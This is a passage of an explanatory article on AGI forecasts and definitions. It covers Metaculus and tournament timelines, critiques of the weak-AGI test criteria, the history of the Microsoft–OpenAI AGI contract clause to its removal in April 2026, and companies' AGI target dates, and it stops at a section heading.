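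Metaculus has separate questions on tests that resemble individual parts of its AGI questions, and their forecast dates are earlier than those for the combined questions. The median for *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), which covers the Hendrycks question set, was July 2025. In October 2025, the median for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the median for the general AI question was June 2033. The Turing test in the separate question is, if anything, stricter. The four-year gap presumably comes from the general question's robotics requirement, its requirement for one unified system, and the greater chance that at least one of several requirements is met late. Part of the gap may also arise because different people answered the two questions.

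### How the dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

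The figures for March 2023 are approximate because *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gave them as numbers of years away. Over the several years before that post, the forecast dates had moved rapidly closer. The Decoder reported one forecast date for weakly general AI that was about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020.

For the next three years, the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, 23 months away in January 2025, and 24 months away in both October 2025 and June 2026. In the latest listing, it is roughly a year away. The forecast date for general AI slipped by more than three years during 2025, then moved more than two years earlier after June 2026.

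The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for general AI has stayed very wide. In August 2025, it ran from November 2027 to December 2041. By June 2026, it ran from March 2029 to June 2041, so the early end had moved 16 months later and the late end six months earlier.

### Why the dates receded while AI advanced

The median moved later partly because time passed. As with Anna and Ben, a median date gets later when a year goes by without an arrival, even if nobody has become more pessimistic.

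The forecast for weakly general AI from the start of 2025 shows how large this effect is. It put about 27% of its probability before mid-October 2025. Half of the remaining 73% is 36.5%, so the new median should fall where the old curve reached 27 + 36.5 = 63.5%. That is somewhere in the first half of 2028, depending on how the probability is spread between the 50% and 75% marks. The actual median in October 2025 was October 2027. It had slipped by ten months, less than this effect alone would produce, so forecasters had if anything become slightly more optimistic.

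For general AI, by contrast, at least half of the slip in the median came from people changing their forecasts or from different people forecasting. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2026, so no more than about 10% can plausibly have lapsed by October 2025. That would move the median from April 2030 to late 2031 at most, but the actual median was June 2033.

Some of those people may not have been forecasting the written criteria. Anyone who reads only the title has to use their own idea of general AI, and their date will then move with the general mood about AI. Another Metaculus question, on how many months will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, offers some evidence of this. Its median in the latest listing was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first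 general AI system. But a superintelligent AI should already be able to answer multiple-choice questions and assemble a model car, as the general AI criteria require. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, in October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI, which is hard to explain if everyone was reading the criteria.

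The record on shorter-term questions gives mixed grounds for trusting the crowd. In the discussion under Leong's post, Vasco Grilo listed Brier scores for Metaculus forecasts on AI. A Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A year before resolution, the community's forecasts scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than always answering 50%, and 0.145 on 334 questions of all kinds. Metaculus's own prediction, which is separate from the community's, did much better on the same 13 AI questions, at 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and these scores don't measure skill at forecasting decades ahead.

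### Whether only an Atari game remains

The other possible reason for the delay is that AI has in substance passed most of the tests, but nobody has completed the full set. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued this on X on February 14, 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises his post as crediting OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT score, which left only the "classic Atari game".

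Mollick returned to the subject on March 10, when he cited Stefan Schubert to point out that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). The medians only partly support this, since the forecast was 2028 both a month before ChatGPT's release and in June 2026. It is still remarkable that the date was the same after three and a half years of rapid progress. Smith's *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (2026) quotes Mollick as adding that the labs "could do the funniest thing right now". He presumably meant that one of them could train a model on the game and close the question.

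Mollick's list names three different models for three tests, but the question requires one system to pass all four. This is probably a small obstacle, because a later model can usually do what its predecessors did. It is more doubtful whether the individual tests count.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from 2023, describes the 2018 finals, in which four judges each questioned four pairs of one bot and one human, for 25 minutes a pair. A bot had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal. Even a bot that imitated a person perfectly could fail by chance, because if all four judges had to guess, it would have about a 69% chance (11/16) of fooling at least two.

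The organisers ran the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) therefore resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. The weakly general question remains open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Somebody now has to stage a comparable test, or the question's judges have to accept a substitute.

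The obvious substitute is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which interrogators talked by text to a person and a machine at once and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran Turing's three-player game with an earlier model, and only one participant mistook it for the human. Their participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and they suggest that shorter time limits may explain why models passed in other studies. The two experiments used different models and different rules, so they do not show how GPT-4.5 would do against expert judges in 25-minute rounds.

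A capable model can also fail a Turing test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise the refusal. A chatbot can also give itself away by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of a bot that knows the exact population of Norway when most people would have no idea. A developer could train a model to avoid both giveaways, but the question requires somebody to build and test such a system.

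The written tests also have problems. The Winograd criterion specifies a robust version of the challenge, so a good score on the original sentences may not meet it. The SAT criterion, as worded in 2023, allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for an outsider to check that, and data drawn from much of the internet very likely includes more than ten. Even a simpler Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which covered the period up to 2025, was at one point closed to new forecasts at 70% and still unresolved.

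*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult because the player has to explore for a long time before earning any reward, and a language model also has to keep up with the game. When GPT-4 was new, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained version could pass the three other tests, but thought it was much too slow to play in real time. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* later tested how close a general agent had come, using OpenAI's Operator, which controls a computer through the screen. Across several games, Operator had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

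The same author considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed broad ability with language and Agent57 did the same with Atari games. But the question requires a unified system, so two separate systems don't qualify. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) once gave a median of April 2026 for AI learning the game in under 30 minutes, a much stricter limit than 100 hours. They evidently expected some AI to master the game quickly, but it is less clear who has a serious reason to teach it to a large language model.

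Mollick is therefore roughly right about ability, though he counts several tests as passed that nobody has run under the stated conditions. The date on which the weakly general AI question resolves now depends partly on whether anyone runs them. As AI improves, the tests become easier to pass but less interesting to the laboratories that could pass them.

### The same idea in a forecasting tournament

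The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar bundle in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, along with a question that worked quite differently. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The "Advanced AI" bundle took three parts from Metaculus's general question: the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the questions across many fields and the APPS programming problems. It replaced the model car task with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On October 31, 2022, the day the tournament's forecasts closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later for a bundle with a video game in place of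 robotics, so who was forecasting mattered more here than the exact list of tests.

The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, so its answer depended on one person's opinion instead of a list of tests.

| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
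| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

If the chance rises at a steady rate between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2056 for the experts. These dates are about 17 and 10 years later, respectively, than the same groups' dates for the bundle of four tests. Both groups apparently expected a system to pass the tests well before it convinced Bostrom.

A question like this avoids the problem of obsolete tests, because Bostrom can take into account how AI turns out. But forecasters have to predict one man's standards as well as the technology. Bostrom will be 77 in 2050, and the superforecasters put more than half of their probability on the years between then and 2100, so somebody else would probably have to give a verdict late in the century.

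A survey after the tournament produced lower figures again. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI with an equally profound effect on the world. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Both groups had given higher chances to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, a deadline twenty years earlier. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and its respondents were not all the same people who had answered the Bostrom question. Even so, forecasters seem to have considered the labour definition much harder to meet than either a set of tests or Bostrom's approval.

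### The case for fixed criteria

In March 2023, Jonathan Yan replied to Leong's post by asking why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that the forecast was really about the question's specific resolution criteria, which he quoted in full. The main defence of such questions is that they resolve only on their stated criteria. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could announce in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Brockman could date it to September 2026, without resolving either question. Sceptics likewise cannot add a fifth test if a unified system passes the four.

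Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* lacked this protection. It was to resolve yes if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms because they thought industry experts were biased. Another bet against it, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system, although the market's rule mentioned neither.

Written criteria also give people something definite to argue about. The two Metaculus questions had 682 and 670 comments in the latest listing, and many of the difficulties with them, from chatbots' refusals to the SAT training data, came up in discussions among forecasters. (Not all of the discussion is so useful. In October 2025, the "key factors" listed for weakly general AI included an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.)

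This defence is weaker when the criteria change. Dropping the 75% minimum in every subject may well have been sensible, but it made the general question easier while people were forecasting it, so medians from before and after the change refer to slightly different thresholds. The change cannot explain why the date moved more than two years earlier after June 2026, because Metaculus had made it by March.

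Another way to fix a flawed question is to open a better one and leave the original unchanged. The question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test is a better version of the conversational part. The test must last at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants must have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. These rules remove most of the doubt about what counts as a pass. In October 2025 this question had 175 forecasters, while the weakly general question, which refers to a prize that no longer exists, had about 1,700.

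## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it some of its rights only until AGI arrived, so AGI's arrival would have changed what the companies owed each other. They rewrote this part of the contract twice before dropping it.

| Period | What counted as AGI | Who judged | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to early 2023 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI |
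| Early 2023 to October 2025 | The same, plus a test of "sufficient AGI" based on profits | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft approving the method for the profit test | Microsoft would lose access to new models, its exclusive rights, or both (accounts differ) |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | A definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights but keep access to models until 2032 |
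| Since April 27, 2026 | – | – | Revenue payments and Microsoft's licence to models and products no longer depend on AGI |

### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return, it received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. OpenAI said that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

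Microsoft was therefore buying access only to what OpenAI made before it reached AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), the board "determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences do not cover the resulting system. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company Microsoft had invested in.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about giving up the rights to AGI. The Information later reported that people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy at the time, so Microsoft seemed to be giving up nothing of value.

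The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has almost the same definition, but with "systems" in the plural. Read strictly, the contract requires a single system that outperforms humans at most of this work, while several specialised systems could together satisfy the charter. The drafters may not have intended any difference, but a court might have had to decide whether the wording created one.

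A court would also have had to interpret "most". Suppose AI outperforms people in occupations that account for 60% of working hours but 40% of wages. It then outperforms them at most work if work is measured by hours, but not if it is measured by wages. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that it may be impossible to measure any of this before companies put the AI to work, which they might delay for legal or ethical reasons.

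Physical work is another difficulty, because the contract's definition is not limited to "cognitive tasks", the phrase Fortune (2025) used to describe OpenAI's public definition. Construction, nursing and farming are economically valuable, so an AI that outperformed people at every desk job might still not meet the contract's definition.

### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the new agreement added a financial test. The sum in that test comes from OpenAI's structure. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a "capped-profit" company beneath its nonprofit to raise money from investors while limiting how much they could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email at the time that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted it was "terribly constraining".

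By 2023, the cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI was $92 billion, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relays reporting by The Information. The cap was about seven times Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion. Under the new test, OpenAI had "sufficient AGI" once its board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the board's method for deciding this.

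The test made commercial sense for Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI had AI that could pay its investors in full. But it is an odd measure of AI, because profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on ability. If three companies with equally capable systems cut their prices to win customers, none of them might look able to earn $100 billion, while a company with a monopoly on something much less general might earn it easily. The test also needs a time limit, because a product that earns $5 billion a year for twenty years will reach $100 billion.

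Journalists have described the test slightly differently. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that said the companies would consider AGI achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate those profits, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, summarising the same reporting, said a system needed to generate the profits in addition to outperforming humans at most work. It also noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

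Two Wired articles from 2025 differ on whether OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from AGI just by declaring, on its own, that OpenAI had reached it. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations*, the board's declaration was enough, and "sufficient AGI" was a separate test that needed Microsoft's agreement. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract*, OpenAI had to meet both conditions before it could withhold its technology.

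The difference could have been worth years of access. Write B for the date on which the board declares AGI and S for the date on which OpenAI establishes sufficient AGI. If the board's declaration was enough, Microsoft would lose its access at B. If OpenAI had to meet both conditions, Microsoft would lose it at

T = max(B, S).

Suppose the board had declared AGI in 2026 and the two companies had agreed in 2031 that the profit test was met. Microsoft's access would have ended in either 2026 or 2031, depending on how the clause was read. Microsoft could have influenced when the profit test was met by arguing over the method, but it had no say in the board's declaration.

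The trial exhibit does not settle whether a declaration by OpenAI's board was sufficient by itself. It confirms that the 2019 definition was about work, not profits, but the companies wrote that definition more than three years before they added the profit test. Fortune and GeekWire both describe a board declaration as sufficient by itself, as did OpenAI's own account of its structure, which was still online in July 2024, after the 2023 agreement. These accounts make it somewhat more likely that the board's declaration was enough.

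Both of Wired's accounts may also be partly right, if the two tests had different consequences. The Decoder connects the 2019 clause with Microsoft's access to the technology, and the "sufficient AGI" test with its exclusive rights. A company can lose exclusivity but keep access, so the board's declaration might have been enough to end one and not the other. Only the text of the 2023 agreement could confirm this.

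### Why OpenAI gained from an early date and Microsoft from a late one

OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. GeekWire puts that revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, so the payments were worth at least $4 billion a year, or more than $300 million a month. Under the terms in force from October 2025, the payments would have stopped once a panel verified AGI. Verification would also have freed OpenAI to offer its models to other companies, so a later date would have preserved Microsoft's advantage over its competitors for longer.

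The chief executives' views of AGI matched these interests. In 2025, while the companies were renegotiating the contract, Altman suggested that AGI was near, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype. Nadella said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year, several times the usual rate. Each may have sincerely believed what he said. But Aguilera Briones asks who gains from a particular verdict, and here each company clearly stood to gain from the one its chief executive's view supported. Either company would have found it hard to persuade the other that its view was disinterested.

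OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, perhaps partly because Microsoft could retaliate. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose written into its founding documents. It needed Microsoft's consent, because major decisions required the approval of investors who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

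Microsoft used this veto to try to remove the AGI clause, and OpenAI at first refused to give it up. As one compromise, they discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the clause but moved its threshold further into the future. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030. Microsoft therefore risked losing OpenAI's AGI while barred from building its own.

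### OpenAI's unreleased paper on five levels

During the same period, OpenAI was also describing its progress in a way that did not depend on a single threshold. In July 2024 it showed its employees a scale with five levels, which The Decoder lists:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can make new inventions.
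5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Managers told staff that OpenAI was about to reach the second level of the scale. The Decoder matched the charter's definition of AGI to the fifth level, though an AI might well outperform people at most jobs before it could run a whole organisation. Fortune noted that such a scale suggests steady progress, but that OpenAI could still announce a sudden breakthrough and skip a level or two.

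OpenAI's researchers also wrote a paper, which the company did not release, on five levels of general AI capability. Wired reported in 2025 that the paper avoided a single definition of AGI because the term was too vague, and too binary for a capability that comes in degrees.

Publishing the paper could have been awkward for OpenAI. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the paper, in which OpenAI's own researchers called the concept too vague to use. Microsoft might also have used the published scale to argue that the latest model was only at the second or third level. Wired reported a claim that the contract was one reason the paper stayed unpublished. OpenAI denied holding it back to protect its relationship with Microsoft. Companies leave papers unpublished for many reasons, including doubts about their quality, so OpenAI's possible motive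 does not establish that the claim is true.

### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies reached a new agreement on October 28, 2025. Microsoft approved the restructuring and took a stake of about 27% in the new corporation, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration.

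In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) listed what would change with AGI and what would not.

| Right, payment or limit | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | Until AGI |
| Microsoft's access to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
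| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| The sharing of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI |
| A limit on computing power for any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declared AGI |

This made AGI much less important to Microsoft, which would now keep its access to models after AGI arrived. Microsoft could also pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to stay within a limit on computing power, which was well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. The companies could set this limit without defining AGI, because engineers can count the calculations used in training.

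The announcement describes the end of these terms in three ways, which could have led to different dates. The limit on computing power would end with a declaration of AGI, the revenue share would end when the panel verified it, and the exclusive rights would last "until" AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the revenue share for the six months between would have come to about $2 billion at the 2025 rate. The contract may well include a rule for the exclusive rights that the announcement left out.

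Verification by the panel protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI, which it had reportedly worried about. The announcement gave the panel a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so the panel could not address a late declaration. This probably mattered little, because OpenAI gained from declaring early. But if OpenAI had preferred to wait, for instance to avoid attention from regulators, the announcement described no way for Microsoft to ask the panel for a verdict.

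The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint interview, Altman and Nadella did not agree on a definition of AGI or a timeline for it. The Decoder reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, before signing a contract in October that depended on it.

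An independent judge is better than one who works for one of the parties. But to judge whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, an expert still has to decide what "most" means and whether physical work counts. Experts with different definitions could reach different verdicts on the same system, as in Aguilera Briones's test.

### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to explain that the agreement between the two companies had not changed. OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were the same as before. The public could not check that definition because the 2019 and 2025 contracts were both still private.

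Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended their agreement again. The announcement from OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI.

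Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, an article for The Verge. The published terms largely support them. The exclusive rights and the payments had both depended on AGI in October. Now the exclusive rights were gone, and the payments had a final year and a maximum amount. The April announcement does not mention Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, which had been due to end no later than 2030, or the limit on computing power for any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology.

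OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, but the cap on total payments protected it if its revenue grew very quickly. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights but could now count on payments that no declaration would interrupt. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company whose obligation to pay Microsoft a fifth of its revenue depended on the verdict of an unnamed panel.

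A little over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman expects people to associate with the arrival of AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. The April terms allowed OpenAI to announce an "AGI era" without changing what it owed.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

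Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024 and asked the court to decide whether AGI had arrived. He claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI. If he was right, Microsoft's licence did not cover GPT-4, although Microsoft was already building products on OpenAI's technology.

Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the contract's definition, because GPT-4 could write and program well but could not do most jobs without constant supervision. Still, he had identified a gap in the contract. The board decided when OpenAI had attained AGI, and the published terms had no provision for a board that stayed silent about a system that met the definition.

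By the time the case reached trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, it had shifted to Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by abandoning its nonprofit mission. He testified on April 28, the day after Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause. He recalled that in the founders' early discussions, any for-profit arm would have a limit on its profits and would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In his account, AGI was therefore meant to end the entire for-profit arm, not just Microsoft's licence.

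Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that this was not "a technical case", according to The Information. She also stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

In May, the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), an interview with the winning lawyers. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) valued the suit at $150 billion. Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not settle any question about GPT-4. No court has yet ruled on whether an AI system is AGI.

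### Amazon's redacted milestone

Early reports suggested that Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI would also include an AGI condition. The Information reported in February that part of the money might depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI (*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*). Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI met the conditions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon's $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*.

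The version of the agreement that Amazon made public does not show whether achieving AGI would have required Amazon to pay the remaining money. Amazon had to pay it after a "Mandatory Funding Event". One such event was OpenAI filing to go public, and another was a milestone whose definition Amazon redacted. The milestone could have been AGI, but it could equally have been a sales figure or the completion of a data centre.

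Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it arrives. This does not strictly exclude a deal of the kind that The Information described, in which Amazon would have started providing money when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft's rights, by contrast, would have stopped at that point. Most people still took Altman's statement as a denial of the report.

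If the milestone was AGI, the incentives were the same as in the Microsoft contract. OpenAI would have gained $35 billion from an early date, and Amazon could have kept its money longer with a late one. Amazon completed the funding in July 2026, so the two companies no longer have a reason to argue about the date. The payment alone does not show what the milestone was or whether OpenAI had reached it.

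### AGI compared with hurricanes and drug approvals

Reuters compares the AGI clause with triggers in two other industries. A trigger is an event written into a contract that changes the parties' rights or payments when it occurs. One of the industries is insurance, where insurers sell catastrophe bonds to investors, who receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a particular disaster happens. Early catastrophe bonds were often unclear about what counted as a trigger. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their agreement covered.

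Insurers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. These reflect what the insurer cares about less directly than its actual losses do. A storm can destroy a town without passing over the instrument, just as a cellar can flood when the river is at 3.9 metres. Both sides accept some mismatch because it costs them less than a lawsuit.

The 2019 clause defined AGI in terms close to what the parties cared about, which was AI powerful enough to transform the economy, but nobody could measure that. The 2023 profit test added a number, but the board still had to forecast how much a system could earn, and forecasts are easy to dispute. Profits that OpenAI had already earned would have been a much better trigger, since accountants could have added them up.

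Drug approval is a more encouraging comparison. When a large company buys a small one with an experimental drug, they often disagree about what the drug is worth, so the buyer can promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves it by a certain date. Officials have to weigh the trial results, which takes more judgement than measuring wind speed, and they sometimes get it wrong. But the agency would make the decision even without the contract, has no share in the payment, and announces its decision on a definite day.

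The expert panel of 2025 was an attempt at something similar, and it could have worked if the companies had published its criteria and let outsiders see its reasons. It would still have lacked the agency's standing, because it existed only because of the contract and nobody else needed its verdict. A company that lost billions of dollars on the decision would have had good reason to challenge how the panel worked and who had chosen it.

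By this standard the AGI clause was a poor trigger in all its versions, though the panel improved the last one. The companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. In April 2026 they replaced AGI with the years 2030 and 2032 and a sum of money, none of which needs an expert to interpret.

### The clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission

The clause also had a purpose beyond money. According to The Decoder, it was originally meant to keep technology that could change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes a similar aim, to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. OpenAI had said in 2019 that its mission required it to share the economic benefits of AGI widely, which would have been hard if it had already sold the rights.

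For this purpose, a vague definition has some advantages. Nobody in 2019 knew what powerful AI would look like. Anthony wrote the Metaculus question on weakly general AI six months after Microsoft's investment, and it now depends partly on a chatbot prize that no longer exists. A list of tests in the contract would probably have aged just as badly. Microsoft might have lost its rights because a system passed a video game test, or kept them because a system that could run a company could not pass for human. A board with discretion could have considered developments nobody had foreseen.

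This defence needs a board that is independent and knows what the company is building. The record on both is poor. OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to testimony that GeekWire reviewed. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a preview of existing technology, so the board had not missed a breakthrough. But directors who learn of a major product this way are not well placed to notice AGI.

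A year later, the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days under a new board. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, but while Altman was negotiating his return, he texted Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible directors, and they rejected some of the names. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, therefore had a say in choosing the directors who would be able to make one.

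The safeguard had also lost most of its effect before the companies removed it. From October 2025, Microsoft had rights to models made after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", whatever the panel decided. The nonprofit, which had once controlled the company, became a minority shareholder. The remaining parts of the clause affected revenue, exclusivity and research methods, which matter far more to the two companies than to anyone else.

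The fixed dates agreed in April 2026 are clearer, but they stay the same whatever AI can do. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that can do most of the world's work, Microsoft will have a licence to it for another four years. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board could have withheld that system from Microsoft if it recognised the system as AGI and was willing to face the lawsuit.

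## Company target dates and declarations of AGI

On October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let an expert panel verify AGI, someone asked Sam Altman on a livestream when AGI would happen. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and the change would take a number of years. He did give a target date of March 2028 for "a true automated AI researcher", and said OpenAI would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

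Other companies have also put dates on things that are not quite AGI, or have talked about AGI without a date.

| Company | What would arrive | Date of statement | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | "AGI" | 2024 | Within five years |
| OpenAI | "Automated AI research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | "True automated AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 |
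| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Anthropic (Jack Clark, co-founder) | AI that can develop its own successors | May 2026 | Possibly by the end of 2028 |
| Google DeepMind (Shane Legg) | "Minimal AGI" | 2025 | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | "AGI", with world growth of 10% a year as the test | 2025 | None |

OpenAI's two dates from October 2025 are targets for its own work, so only OpenAI can meet them. Anthropic's date is a forecast about the whole industry, so a competitor's model could make it come true.

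### The research intern of September 2026

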